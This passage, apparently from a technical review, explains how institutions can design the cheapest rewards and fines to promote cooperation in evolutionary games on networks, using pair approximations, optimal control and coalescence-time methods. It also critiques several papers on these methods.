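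On a ring, suppose a defector next to a cooperator switches to cooperation. If its other neighbour is a defector, the border moves by one place and the number of mixed pairs stays the same. If its other neighbour is a cooperator, two mixed pairs disappear. The change in pairs therefore depends on how often a defector stands between two cooperators, which is a count of triples. That triple forms when two defectors stand between two cooperators and one of them switches, so the equation for triples requires groups of four. Each equation depends on larger groups, which need their own equation, and this is called the closure problem. The series ends only when the group includes the whole network, and the planner must then track 2^N configurations again.

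Payoffs make the equations longer because the chance that one player copies another depends on what both earn, which depends in turn on their other neighbours. Szabó and Fáth work out that on a lattice where each player has four neighbours, a single act of copying depends on the strategies of eight players. If payoffs had no effect, this difficulty would disappear: under pairwise comparison, switches to and from cooperation would cancel on average, and the expected share of cooperators would stay constant. Exact results usually assume weak selection partly because it stays close to that case.

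Researchers otherwise cut the series short by estimating large groups from small ones. Pair approximation estimates the frequency of a triple XYZ as

P(XYZ) ≈ P(XY) × P(YZ)/P(Y).

The formula gives a wrong estimate for the ring with three adjacent cooperators. Reading clockwise, one pair in six is a cooperator followed by a defector, one in six is the reverse, and half the players defect. From these fractions, the formula estimates that one triple in 18 is a defector between two cooperators, but the ring has no such triples.

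Such errors can change the conclusion. On the four-neighbour lattice with almost no noise, pair approximation predicts that cooperators survive when the temptation b is as high as 2, but in simulations they die out as soon as b exceeds 1. Approximations based on larger groups of players are more accurate. At K = 0.4, one based on blocks of nine puts the extinction point at b = 1.066, close to the 1.073 found in simulations. But nine players have 512 possible patterns of cooperation and defection. Even after symmetry reduces that number, the equations are so long that researchers solve them by computer and don't obtain a formula for the cheapest incentive.

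### What the institution has to decide

The institution also has more options on a network. In a well-mixed population it chooses one reward, or at most one for each possible number of cooperators. On a network it can also base rewards on players' positions. When the three cooperators on the ring are adjacent, the middle one has no defecting neighbour, so under pairwise comparison its payoff cannot affect the next change. The institution could skip that player and save a third of its spending in that step. When cooperators and defectors alternate, all three cooperators have defecting neighbours, so any of their payoffs can affect the next change.

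An unrestricted policy must set an amount for every player in every configuration, paid as a reward if the player cooperates or charged as a fine if it defects. The ring of six needs 6 × 64 = 384 amounts, or 40 if equivalent positions are treated alike. An irregular network of 100 players may have no equivalent positions, in which case its policy needs 100 × 2^100 amounts, or about 1.3 × 10³². The institution also can't choose these amounts one at a time, because each payment changes which configurations are likely later and therefore how much the institution will have to pay then.

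In practice, researchers restrict the policy in advance. If the reward depends only on how many of a cooperator's neighbours cooperate, a lattice with four neighbours requires just five amounts, one for each number from zero to four. A computer can search for the best five, but a policy of another kind might still be cheaper. The vast number of possible policies does not prove that the cheapest one is hard to find, since a computer can quickly find the shortest route on a road map that also offers a vast number of routes. Showing that no fast method exists takes a separate proof, which computer scientists have so far given for some closely related problems.

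## What does the pair approximation say about the cheapest incentive?

The pair approximation replaces the 2^N configurations of a network with two numbers: the share of cooperators, and the chance that a cooperator's neighbour also cooperates. Wang and colleagues (2023) used it to derive the cheapest reward and the cheapest fine under each of the four update rules. Theirs is the main analytical result on the cost of incentives on networks. It covers the donation game on a regular network where each player has k > 2 neighbours. The institution pays every cooperator, or fines every defector, μ per interaction until cooperation reaches a target.

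### From pairs to a single equation

Let p be the share of cooperators, q_C the chance that a cooperator's neighbour cooperates, and q_D the chance that a defector's neighbour cooperates. Any two of these determine the third, because the links between cooperators and defectors are the same whichever end one counts them from:

p(1 − q_C) = (1 − p)q_D.

Under death-birth updating, the k neighbours of a player who has died compete for its place. Wang and colleagues treat the strategies of those neighbours, and of the neighbours' own neighbours, as independent draws, which is where the approximation comes in. A competing cooperator and a competing defector each have k − 1 neighbours besides the dead player, so the cooperator's payoff exceeds the defector's on average by

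b(k − 1)(q_C − q_D) + k(μ − c).

The first term is the extra help a cooperator receives because its neighbors tend to be cooperators. The second is the reward minus the cost of helping, over k interactions. A fine on defectors has the same effect on the difference.

The share of cooperators drifts in one direction only because payoffs matter, so p changes at a rate proportional to the selection intensity w. But neighbours come to resemble one another even when payoffs have no effect, because copying puts like next to like. Apart from small terms containing w, q_C changes at the rate

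(2/k)(1 − q_C)[1 − (k − 1)(q_C − q_D)].

When w is small, q_C therefore settles before p changes much. At that point the square bracket is zero, so q_C − q_D = 1/(k − 1). For example, if each player has four neighbours (k = 4) and a randomly chosen half of the players cooperate, q_C and q_D both start at 1/2 and approach 2/3 and 1/3 respectively within a few rounds.

With q_C settled, the first term is simply b, the value of the one extra helper behind the rule b/c > k, and the payoff difference becomes b + k(μ − c). One equation for p remains:

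dp/dt = w × (k − 2)/(k − 1) × [b + k(μ − c)] × p(1 − p).

Time is measured in rounds of N updates, so each player updates once per round on average. The factor (k − 2)/(k − 1) reflects clustering, which leaves fewer links between cooperators and defectors. This factor is zero on a ring, where k = 2, so the theory does not apply there.

*Optimally combined incentive for cooperation among interacting agents in population games* (Wang, Cao and Chen, 2023) justifies the separation of fast and slow changes more rigorously. For pairwise comparison, it uses a theorem by Neil Fenichel to show that the single equation follows the pair of equations closely when w is small enough. The theorem does not cover the earlier step from the network to the two equations, which still relies on treating neighbours as independent.

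### The smallest and the cheapest incentive

Cooperation grows under death-birth updating if b + k(μ − c) is positive, which means that μ must exceed c − b/k. Wang and colleagues repeat the derivation for the other three rules and then find the incentive that reaches the target at the lowest total cost:

| Update rule | Incentive must exceed | Cheapest incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Death-birth | c − b/k | 2(ck − b)/k |
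| Birth-death | c | 2c |
| Imitation | c − b/(k + 2) | 2[c(k + 2) − b]/(k + 2) |
| Pairwise comparison | c | 2c |

In every row, the cheapest incentive is exactly twice the smallest effective one. It is the same for rewards and fines and stays constant throughout. When b/c exceeds k under death-birth updating, or k + 2 under imitation, cooperation spreads without the institution spending anything.

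For birth-death and pairwise comparison, the optimal incentives in the table do not depend on b or k. Wang, Cao and Chen find the same optimum of 2c for pairwise comparison in a large well-mixed population. Under these two rules, the network changes how fast cooperation spreads and what the campaign costs, but not how large the incentive should be.

### Why the cheapest incentive never changes

Wang and colleagues measure the cost of rewards by adding up (kNpμ)²/2 over time, with 1 − p in place of p for fines. They minimise this cost with the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation, a standard tool of optimal control theory, which studies how best to steer a changing system. *Exploring optimal institutional incentives for public cooperation* (2019) had already applied this method to well-mixed populations.

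Let J(p) be the lowest cost still to come when the share of cooperators is p. At each moment the institution weighs what it spends now against how much that spending reduces the future bill. If it is already spending optimally, the two balance:

0 = min over μ of [(kNpμ)²/2 + J′(p) × dp/dt].

J does not depend on the time, because the institution has no deadline. Setting the derivative with respect to μ to zero gives μ in terms of J′(p), and substituting this back leaves two solutions. One is J′(p) = 0, which corresponds to paying nothing and lets the population slide into defection. The other, under death-birth updating, is

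J′(p) = −2N²(k − 1)(ck − b)p/[w(k − 2)(1 − p)],

and it gives μ = 2(ck − b)/k.

A shorter route leads to the same answer. To get from its starting level to its target, the population must pass through every level of cooperation in between. Raising p by a small amount takes a time inversely proportional to dp/dt, so the cost of that small step is the rate of spending divided by dp/dt. Under death-birth updating this is

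(a factor that depends on p but not on μ) × μ²/(b + k(μ − c)).

The institution can therefore minimise the second factor separately at each level. This factor does not depend on p, so the same μ minimises it at every level. Setting the derivative to zero gives 2(b + k(μ − c)) = kμ, so μ = 2(c − b/k).

The incentive is constant, then, because the smallest effective incentive is constant, and that in turn holds because the donation game has the same payoff gap at every level of cooperation once the neighbourhoods have settled. The absence of a deadline matters too. Suppose that each round of delay also had a fixed price, and write m for the smallest effective incentive. The same calculation then gives

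μ = m + √(m² + L),

where L is proportional to the price of delay and, for rewards, to 1/p². The best reward would start high, while there were few cooperators to pay, and fall as they multiplied. The best fine would do the opposite. Wang and colleagues themselves suggest that a varying incentive may be better when speed matters.

They add that an institution using a constant incentive can save the expense of monitoring the population. The saving is smaller than it sounds, because the institution still has to know who cooperated in each interaction to pay or fine the right people, and it has to notice when the target has been reached.

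### The role of the squared cost

Wang and colleagues work through a population of 100 with four neighbours each, b = 2, c = 1 and w = 0.01. Half the players cooperate at first and the target is 99%. Under death-birth updating the smallest effective incentive is 0.5 and the cheapest is 1. The effect of other choices follows from the equation for dp/dt. This table is for fines:

| Fine per interaction | Rounds to reach 99% | Squared cost | Plain total of fines |
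|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1,723 | 2,085,000 | 61,500 |
| 0.75 | 689 | 1,303,000 | 30,700 |
| 1 | 345 | 1,159,000 | 20,500 |
| 1.5 | 172 | 1,303,000 | 15,400 |
| 2 | 115 | 1,545,000 | 13,700 |
| 5 | 38 | 3,218,000 | 11,400 |

The squared cost is lowest at a fine of 1, as the theory predicts, but a fine of 1.5 costs only 12% more and reaches the target in half the time.

The last column adds up the fines without squaring them, and it has no minimum. With a linear cost, the quantity to minimise is μ/(b + k(μ − c)) instead of μ²/(b + k(μ − c)), and it keeps falling as μ grows. Doubling a large incentive doubles the spending per round but slightly more than halves the number of rounds, so the total falls towards about 10,200 without reaching it. The best policy would therefore be the largest possible fine for the shortest possible time.

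The result therefore depends on squaring the cost. If the rate of spending were raised to another power a > 1, the cheapest incentive would be a/(a − 1) times the smallest effective one: three times for a = 1.5, twice for a = 2, and one and a half times for a = 3. The factor of two in the formulas comes from the exponent, not from the network. A squared cost might suit an agency that finds it increasingly hard to raise money quickly. For an agency with a fixed sum to spend over several years, the natural measure is total spending, without squaring.

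The model also does not hold for very large incentives, because its equation assumes that payoffs only slightly affect who copies whom. Once an incentive is large enough to make copying almost certain, raising it further increases the cost without speeding up the spread of cooperation, so the optimum would again be finite, even with a linear cost.

With the same linear cost, Duong and Han reached a seemingly opposite conclusion under weak selection, that the smallest sufficient reward is the cheapest. The results differ because their model starts with a single mutant. A larger reward shortens the path to full cooperation but also makes the population more likely to get there. In a large population under weak selection, these two effects nearly cancel, so the number of payments stays about the same while each payment grows. Wang and colleagues start with half the population cooperating and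 treat full cooperation as certain, so in their model a larger reward only shortens the path. *Cost optimisation of individual-based institutional reward incentives for promoting cooperation* describes the two approaches as complementary, but switching between them changes the starting point and the cost function as well as the mathematics.

### When fines are cheaper than rewards

As in a well-mixed population, rewards and fines of the same size differ in cost only because they reach different people. Write p₀ for the initial share of cooperators and τ for the share of defectors that the institution will tolerate at the end. The total cost is a common factor multiplied by

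p₀ + τ − 1 + ln((1 − p₀)/τ) for rewards,

p₀ + τ − 1 + ln((1 − τ)/p₀) for fines.

With p₀ = 0.5 and τ = 0.01 these are 3.42 and 0.193, so rewards cost about 18 times as much as fines. The ratio is the same under all four update rules, although the costs themselves differ:

| Update rule | Cheapest incentive | Rounds | Cost of rewards (millions) | Cost of fines (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death-birth | 1 | 345 | 20.5 | 1.16 |
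| Birth-death | 2 | 172 | 41.1 | 2.32 |
| Imitation | 1.33 | 269 | 28.5 | 1.61 |
| Pairwise comparison | 2 | 345 | 82.1 | 4.63 |

These are squared amounts, not sums of money. Under death-birth updating, the institution hands out about 117,000 in rewards or imposes about 20,500 in fines, a ratio of 5.7. Squaring raises the ratio to 18 because it gives the most weight to the rounds with the largest amounts. For rewards, those rounds come at the end, when nearly everyone qualifies.

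The first two rows also show how much network reciprocity saves the institution. The equations for death-birth and birth-death updating differ only in the smallest effective incentive, and the total cost is proportional to that incentive. Under death-birth updating, clustering lowers it from c to c − b/k, which cuts the cost by a fraction b/(ck), here one half. With more neighbours, the fractional saving is smaller and there are more interactions to pay for. With b = 2 and c = 1, the cost under death-birth updating is proportional to k − 1, so going from four neighbours to eight multiplies it by 7/3.

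Wang and colleagues prove that rewards are cheaper only if p₀ is smaller than τ. The cost of a small step at cooperation level p is proportional to p/(1 − p) for rewards and to (1 − p)/p for fines, so rewards at 30% cooperation cost as much as fines at 70%. If the population starts at 10% and the target is 90%, each level below 50% is matched by one equally far above it, so rewards and fines cost the same in total. If the target is 99%, cooperation must also rise from 90% to 99%, where rewards cost more than fines because almost everyone would collect a reward and hardly anyone would pay a fine.

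An ambitious target therefore favours fines even where cooperation is rare. If 5% cooperate at first and the target is 99%, rewards cost 1.8 times as much as fines. Rewards are cheaper only if fewer than 1% cooperate at first or if the target is modest. For example, raising cooperation from 10% to 80% costs about 40% less with rewards than with fines.

### Does the dilemma survive?

If an incentive is larger than c, cooperating gives a higher payoff than defecting whatever the other player does, and the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. Wang and colleagues argue that under death-birth and imitation updating the institution can avoid this, because the network reduces the incentive needed. They are right about the smallest effective incentive, since c − b/k and c − b/(k + 2) are both below c. Their claim that the optimal incentive also preserves the dilemma is true only for some games.

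Under death-birth updating, 2(c − b/k) is less than c only if

b/c > k/2.

Cooperation needs an incentive only if b/c is below k, so the claim holds when b/c lies between k/2 and k. For imitation, the limits are (k + 2)/2 and k + 2. The paper's own example meets neither condition. With b/c = 2 and four neighbours, the death-birth optimum equals c, so players gain nothing by defecting. The imitation optimum is 4/3, which makes cooperation the better choice. On a lattice with eight neighbours, a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, the death-birth optimum is 1.25, which also removes the dilemma.

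An incentive above c would also produce cooperation in a large well-mixed population. When the incentive is that high, the squared cost makes it worth paying more than is needed for cooperation on the network, to finish sooner.

### Simulations and limits

Wang and colleagues also simulated populations of 100 on a square lattice, a random network, a small-world network with a tenth of its links rewired, and a scale-free network, where individuals had four neighbours on average. They compared the predicted optimum with two other incentive levels on each network and under each update rule. The predicted optimum was always the cheapest of the three, though not the fastest.

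This is good evidence that the formula gives a sensible incentive on other networks, but weaker evidence that it gives the best one. The cost curve is shallow near its minimum, so an incentive 20% too high costs only about 3% more, and comparing three levels cannot distinguish the optimum from levels close to it. The formula also needs a value for k, and on irregular networks the average degree can be a poor substitute, as Allen and colleagues showed with the star. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the pair approximation is mainly a method for regular networks, and they suggest a method based on random walks to link the result more closely to the network's structure.

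Chance is a further difficulty with the worked example. The equation for dp/dt describes average change and leaves out random drift, which is strong when 100 players respond only slightly to payoffs. Ohtsuki and colleagues included drift in their version of the pair approximation, and the same calculation can be applied here. A population that starts half cooperative and receives the optimal incentive ends in full cooperation with probability

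1/(1 + e^(−Nwg/2)),

where g is the payoff difference b + k(μ − c). In the example g is 2 and the probability is 73%. It is about 83% under imitation and 88% under the other two rules. In the remaining cases defectors take over for good. An average cost from simulations therefore depends on how the researchers count those runs. With 1,000 players the probability rises above 99.99%, so the deterministic equation suits large populations much better than the small one in the example.

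The total also excludes spending after the target is reached. If the institution stops the incentive at 99%, cooperation declines again because b/c is below k. It declines as fast as it rose, since an incentive of twice the threshold raises cooperation at the same rate as having no incentive lowers it. After another 345 rounds, only half the players would cooperate, unless the last defectors had disappeared by chance. To hold cooperation at 99%, the institution must keep applying the smallest effective incentive, which in the example costs 198 per round in rewards or 2 per round in fines.

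Wang and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They assume weak selection and study only the prisoner's dilemma, leaving out games such as the snowdrift game and the stag hunt, in which the payoff gap changes with the level of cooperation. They also give every cooperator the same reward, regardless of its position on the network, so their optimum is the best only among uniform incentives. A policy that takes account of how many of a player's neighbours cooperate could be cheaper.

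### Mixing rewards and fines

Wang, Cao and Chen let the institution pay each cooperator a fraction r of the incentive and fine each defector the remaining fraction 1 − r. Under pairwise comparison, the total incentive should be 2c for any r, because the payoff gap between a cooperator and a defector always changes by the full amount. The value of r affects only the institution's cost.

If the initial share of cooperators equals the tolerated share of defectors, an even mix is cheapest. Raising cooperation from 10% to 90% with this mix costs 21% less than using either incentive alone. For a target of 99%, a mix is cheaper than fines alone only if fewer than about 21% of players cooperate at the start. If half the players cooperate at the start, fines alone are still cheapest.

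An institution that can switch between rewards and fines, as in Duong and colleagues' hybrid scheme for well-mixed populations, does not need a fixed mix of the two. Compared with fines alone, raising cooperation from 5% to 99% costs 16% less with the best fixed mix and 81% less with a switch from rewards to fines once half the population cooperates. The institution must spend part of that saving on monitoring whether cooperation is above or below one half.

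Simulations by Wang, Cao and Chen on scale-free, small-world and random networks agreed with their predictions about which mix is cheapest. These predictions may well hold on other networks, since the comparison depends mainly on how many people each tool has to reach.

### Local institutions, mistaken players and individual incentives

In the models so far, a single institution covers the whole population. In *Decentralized Incentives for General Well-Being in Networked Public Goods Game*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022) gave each group in a public goods game its own institution, which rewards or fines only that group's members. They again used the pair approximation under weak selection to derive optimal rewards and fines that vary over time. Rewards were cheaper when initial cooperation was below a threshold, and fines were cheaper above it, so this conclusion does not depend on having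 a single institution.

A more recent extension shows what happens when the smallest effective incentive is no longer constant. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiency of cooperation incentives in evolutionary population games under payoff-observation errors*, study well-mixed players who misjudge one another's payoffs. Cooperators see a defector's payoff as 1 − α times its true value, and defectors see a cooperator's payoff as 1 − β times its true value. If α and β are equal, the optimum is still 2c. Otherwise it changes with the share of cooperators p:

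μ = 2[(2 − β)c − (α − β)bp]/[2 − α + (α − β)r],

where r is again the fraction paid as a reward. With α = 0.5, β = 0.1, b = 2, c = 1 and an even mix, the best incentive falls from about 2.2 when cooperators are rare to 1.3 when nearly everyone cooperates. At each level it is still twice the smallest effective incentive, as the short derivation predicts for any squared cost. The same study finds numerically that the cost falls as selection becomes stronger, and that the formula's incentive remains cheaper than the alternatives tested.

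In *Node-Wise Dynamic Optimal Control for Evolutionary Games on General Multilayer Networks*, Aurachman and Punzo (2026) give each player a separate incentive. Each player cooperates to a degree x between 0 and 1. One network determines who plays with whom, and another determines who influences whom. They set the institution's cost to half the sum of the squared incentives and apply the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation to all the players together. They report that the incentives depend on each player's position, and that some players are rewarded while others are punished. They test the method on networks of ten players.

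Their formula requires a certain matrix to be invertible, and whenever it is, the network terms cancel. Each player's incentive is then twice that player's average gain from defecting, where cooperating partners have weight x and defecting partners have weight 1 − x. In the donation game this gain is always c, so every player on every network receives 2c. In any prisoner's dilemma, the incentive is positive for every player.

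The derivation also has a gap that does not arise with a single variable. With one variable, the equation sets the product of two numbers to zero, so at least one of them must be zero. With ten players, it requires only that two lists of ten numbers be perpendicular, which is possible in infinitely many ways. Aurachman and Punzo choose one solution, which they call a candidate, but its ten components must also be the slopes of a single cost function, and generally they are not. They describe the design of optimal incentives for general networks as an open problem, and their formula does not solve it.

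## What can be calculated exactly on any network?

The pair approximation estimates how alike neighbours are. In 2016, Allen and colleagues showed how a computer can calculate this likeness exactly for any two players on any network under weak selection, meaning that payoffs affect copying only slightly. Their method gives the smallest effective reward for each network, but not the cost of paying it.

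### Tracing strategies backwards

Suppose first that payoffs have no effect. Under death-birth updating, whoever fills an empty place copies a random neighbour. That neighbour had earlier copied one of its own neighbours, and so on, so a player's ancestry traced backwards in time is a random walk on the network. Once the walks from two players meet, the players share an ancestor and therefore a strategy.

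The coalescence time τ_ij is the expected number of steps before the walks from players i and j meet, if one of the two walks, picked at random, moves at each step. It is 0 when i and j are the same player, and otherwise

τ_ij = 1 + ½ Σ_k (p_ik τ_kj + p_jk τ_ik),

where p_ik is the probability that a walk at i moves to k. If links differ in strength, stronger links have a proportionally larger p_ik. There is one equation for each pair of players, so 100 players need 4,950 equations, which a computer solves quickly. The closure problem does not arise, because the equation for a pair refers only to other pairs. Allen and colleagues prove that τ_ij is also the expected time for which i and j have different strategies, from the appearance of one mutant in a random place until one strategy has taken over.

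Weak selection adds payoffs as a small correction. To first order, that correction depends only on how strategies would be arranged if payoffs had no effect. Let t_n be the average coalescence time between the two ends of an n-step walk that starts at each player with probability proportional to its degree. Then t₁ compares neighbours. The two ends of a two-step walk share a neighbour and compete for its place when it dies, so t₂ compares competitors, and t₃ compares a player with its competitors' neighbours. If T is the expected time until one strategy takes over, selection favours cooperation when

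−cT + b(T − t₁) > −c(T − t₂) + b(T − t₃).

The left side is what a cooperator earns over that time. It always pays c, and it receives b while its neighbours share its strategy. The right side is the same sum for a random player two steps away. T cancels, which leaves the critical ratio

(b/c)* = t₂/(t₃ − t₁).

On the ring of six, two walks take an average of 5 steps to meet if they start next to each other, 8 if they start two places apart and 9 if they start on opposite sides. A one-step walk always ends next door, so t₁ is 5. Half of all two-step walks return to their starting point and the rest end two places away, so t₂ is 4. Three-quarters of three-step walks end next door and the rest end on the opposite side, so t₃ is 6. The critical ratio is therefore 4/(6 − 5) = 4. In the opening example, a ratio of 3 was enough to favour three cooperators who were side by side. The critical ratio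 is higher because it averages over all the stages a lone cooperator must pass through, some of which are less favourable.

The formula is exact only in the limit of weak selection. Allen and colleagues tested it in simulations of four kinds of irregular network with 100 players, setting the cost of cooperation at 2.5% of fitness, and found it highly accurate.

### Networks that help and networks that don't

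For a regular network the formula becomes

(b/c)* = (N − 2)/(N/k − 2).

When each player has four neighbours, the critical benefit-to-cost ratio is 4.26 for 100 players and 4.05 for 500. This explains why the ratio needed in Ohtsuki and colleagues' simulations was above k, the number of neighbours. If every player is linked to at least half the population, no benefit is large enough to favour cooperation.

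On a star, any two walks of odd length are equivalent, so t₃ equals t₁ and the critical ratio is infinite. The only competition is among leaves, for the hub's place, and the hub has given them all the same help. A cooperating leaf therefore never gains an advantage from the help it brings about. On a complete network, where everyone is linked to everyone, the ratio is −(N − 1). When the ratio is negative, selection can never favour cooperation, but it can favour spite, in which a player gives up some of its own payoff to harm others.

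Small changes can reverse these results. Linking the hubs of two large stars lowers the critical ratio from infinity to 5/2, and linking the hubs of many large stars lowers it to 3/2, which is less than the average degree of 2. Unequal links can help even more. Suppose each of 100 players has a link of strength w to one partner and links of strength 1 to everyone else. Cooperation becomes possible once w exceeds 12. The critical ratio is 9.9 at w = 50 and 4.1 at w = 100, and it approaches 1 as w grows further. Allen and colleagues conclude that strong ties between pairs help cooperation most.

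They also computed the ratio for 1.3 million random networks of 100 to 150 players, and it was positive for 71% of them. It was positive for only 43 of the 112 possible connected networks of six players.

### Adding a reward

Now let an institution pay μ to every cooperator. This lowers the cost of cooperating from c to c − μ, and the condition becomes

μ > c − b(t₃ − t₁)/t₂.

A fine of μ on every defector has the same threshold. The table takes b = 2 and c = 1.

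| Network | Critical b/c | Smallest effective reward |
|---|---|---|
| Many large stars, all hubs linked | 1.5 | none needed |
| Ring of 100 | 2.04 | 0.02 |
| Two large stars, hubs linked | 2.5 | 0.20 |
| Regular, 100 players with four neighbours | 4.26 | 0.53 |
| Large star with its leaves linked in pairs | 8 | 0.75 |
| Star | infinite | 1 |
| Complete network of 100 | −99 | 1.02 |

The pair approximation gave 0.5 for the regular network, which is slightly too low. For the complete network, the threshold is c + b/(N − 1), the payoff gap that an institution must cancel in a well-mixed population. Allen and colleagues prove that the absolute value of the critical ratio is always greater than 1 if there are at least three players. The threshold therefore lies between c − b and c + b on every such network.

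### Why a threshold is not a cost

At the threshold, the population cooperates only half the time in the long run. The formula applies only close to that level, so it cannot give the reward needed to reach a target such as 99% cooperation.

The threshold also does not give the number of payments the institution will make. *Fixation probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak selection* (McAvoy and Allen, 2019) defines the expected number of visits to each configuration before one strategy takes over. Neither McAvoy and Allen nor Allen and colleagues calculate an institution's spending, but its expected value follows from this definition. It is the sum, over all 2^N − 2 mixed configurations, of μ times the number of cooperators times the expected number of visits. The time T cancels out of the threshold but not out of this sum.

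In the limit of weak selection, the sum, which is the expected number of payments, equals the expected number of steps until all N lines of ancestry have merged into one. If one cooperator starts in a random place and payoffs have no effect, the expected number of cooperators stays at 1. Part of that average comes from populations in which everyone already cooperates and the institution has stopped paying. A population reaches that state only after all the lines have merged into one that leads back to the first cooperator. Subtracting these cases from the average gives the result.

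For 100 players this is 9,801 steps on a complete network and 166,650 on a ring, where distant lines take far longer to meet. At the thresholds in the table, the expected cost is about 10,000 on the complete network and 3,400 on the ring. The smallest effective reward is therefore 98% lower on the ring, but the total cost is only two thirds lower.

These two networks are easy because the number of cooperators is enough to describe the population. This holds on a ring because a lone cooperator's descendants always form one block. On an irregular network, calculating the merging time for all N lines requires an equation for every set of players, so the number of equations is again close to 2^N. Simulation can estimate the merging time but gives no formula for it.

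### Rewarding particular players

A similar derivation covers a different reward μ_j for each player j. Let π_j be player j's degree as a share of the sum of all degrees, and s_j the average coalescence time between j and the end of a two-step walk from j. Allen and colleagues do not consider targeted rewards, but their equations imply that selection favours cooperation when

Σ_j π_j s_j μ_j > c t₂ − b(t₃ − t₁).

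The product π_j s_j measures how much rewarding player j helps. It is zero for the hub of a star because every two-step walk from the hub returns there. The hub is each leaf's only neighbour, so it fills any leaf's empty place regardless of its own payoff, and rewarding it has no effect.

The result is very different when two stars with 50 leaves each have linked hubs. When one hub dies, the other hub competes with the leaves to replace it and can spread its strategy to the second star. With b = 2 and c = 1, the institution can pay 0.21 to each of the 102 players when they cooperate, or 1.00 to each of the two hubs. Near neutrality and from a random start, every player cooperates for the same expected time before one strategy takes over, so spending is proportional to the sum of the rewards. That sum is 21.5 when all players are eligible and 2.0 when only the hubs are.

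If cost is linear, the cheapest way to reach the threshold is to pay only the players with the largest π_j s_j. A computer can find these players by solving the equations for pairs. This holds only near neutrality and when the target is one half.

Brendborg, Karras and colleagues (2022), in *Fixation Maximization in the Positional Moran Process*, reach a compatible conclusion for mutants that have a fixed advantage at certain nodes instead of playing a game. Choosing the best k nodes for that advantage is hard in general, but they found that under weak selection a close approximation can be computed in polynomial time.

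The closest work on cooperation itself redirects help instead of money. In *Personalised strategy of allocating social goods in structured populations*, Meng, Cornelius and colleagues (2025) let each cooperator help one chosen neighbour instead of all of them. Their algorithm uses coalescence times to find the choices that minimise the critical ratio. In the best arrangement, players with few neighbours help their best-connected neighbour, and hubs help their least-connected one. A cooperating hub then earns enough for its neighbours to copy it, without supporting a rival hub that defects. They confirmed the algorithm's accuracy on networks of ten players by trying every possible arrangement. Because the algorithm minimises only the critical ratio, it does not give the cost of persuading people to follow the arrangement.

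### Other games

The donation game is a special case, but under weak selection one more number per network is enough for any game between two players. Using the four payoffs introduced earlier (R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, S and T for a cooperator and a defector who meet), a lone cooperator is more likely to take over than a lone defector when

σR + S > T + σP.

The structure coefficient σ shows how much more weight meetings between like players carry than meetings between unlike ones. It depends on the network and the update rule but not on the game, so Allen and colleagues could derive it from the donation game:

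σ = (t₂ + t₃ − t₁)/(t₁ + t₂ − t₃).

In a well-mixed population of 100 it is 0.98, and on a regular network of 100 with four neighbours it is 1.61. A reward adds μ to both R and S, so the smallest effective reward in any such game is

[T − S − σ(R − P)]/(1 + σ).

In the weak prisoner's dilemma with a temptation of 1.5, this gives a reward of 0.26 for the well-mixed population and no reward for the regular network. In simulations on a lattice with the same number of neighbours, cooperators died out at a much lower temptation. But those players used pairwise comparison and responded strongly to payoffs, and a threshold for weak selection under one update rule is a poor guide to strong selection under another.

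The coefficient σ assumes a single mutant. Richter (2018), in *Properties of interaction networks, structure coefficients, and benefit-to-cost ratios*, computed it for other starting arrangements on regular networks of 8 to 14 players. With one cooperator, all networks of the same size and degree have the same σ. With two or more, σ depends on where the cooperators are, and it varies most when about half the players cooperate. Chen and colleagues point out that on a very small network someone could place the first cooperators so that selection favours them. The starting arrangement matters less on large networks.

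### The general theory and its price

McAvoy and Allen extend the method to almost any process in which two types compete in a population of fixed size and structure. Each player has a reproductive value, which is the probability that everyone will eventually descend from it if payoffs have no effect. Under death-birth updating, this is π_j. For any starting arrangement, the chance that cooperators take over is the sum of their reproductive values at the start, plus a correction proportional to the selection intensity. Later *Strategy evolution* models and *Social comparison shapes the evolution of cooperation in structured populations* (2026) use the same expansion.

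The amount of computation depends on what McAvoy and Allen call the degree of the process, D, which is the largest number of players whose strategies are multiplied together in the first-order effect of payoffs on copying. The equations must cover all sets of up to D + 1 players, and solving them for N players takes time that grows as N^(3(D+1)). In the donation game D is 1, so pairs are enough. In a general two-player game D is 2, and finding out whether cooperators do better than chance, not merely better than defectors, requires triples. There are 161,700 triples in a group of 100 players.

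The theory also covers group games, but D can be large when groups are large or when a reward depends on how many of a cooperator's neighbours cooperate. On a lattice where each player has four neighbours, such a reward can involve five strategies at once, so the calculation can require sets of six players. A population of 100 has about 1.2 billion such sets. Symmetry reduces the number needed on a lattice but not on an irregular network. The calculation time grows only polynomially with the population, but the exact calculation soon becomes impractical for the policies an institution might most want to compare.

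### Changing networks and changing games

In *Strategy evolution on dynamic networks*, Su, McAvoy and Plotkin (2023) derive a condition for selection to favour cooperation in populations that switch at random between several networks. In their main example, half the population forms a star and the other half a complete network, with one link between them, and the two halves exchange structures at each switch. If the network stays fixed, the critical ratio for a large population is about −N/2, so selection never favours cooperation. If the network switches about as often as each player updates, the ratio is about 7. The reward per interaction needed for selection to favour cooperation then falls from slightly above c to about c − b/7. The condition assumes weak selection, two strategies, games between pairs, and network changes that do not depend on what the players do, so it does not cover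 people who leave a defector.

In *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) keep the network fixed and let the game change, either at random or in response to the players' behaviour. For example, a pair that cooperates may play a more valuable game next time, which works like a reward that no institution has to fund. They find that such changes help cooperation in donation games but not in two-player public goods games or snowdrift games. In a snowdrift game, both players benefit if either cooperates, and they split the cost if both do. Randomly replacing some donation games with snowdrift games makes the critical ratio on a star finite. The calculation needs coalescence times for three walks as well as two, and again assumes weak selection, two strategies and games between pairs.

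*Strategy evolution on networks under payoff uncertainty and risk preference* (Yu, Sheng and Wang, 2026) is the closest application to fines. In its model, cooperators punish defectors with probability p. Punishment removes a share of a defector's payoff equal to B times the fraction of its neighbours who cooperate. If p and B are both one half, punishing doesn't reduce the punisher's payoff, and players are neutral towards risk, the formulas give a critical ratio of about 12 on a large star and 30 in a well-mixed population of 100. Without punishment, no benefit would be large enough to favour cooperation in either population.

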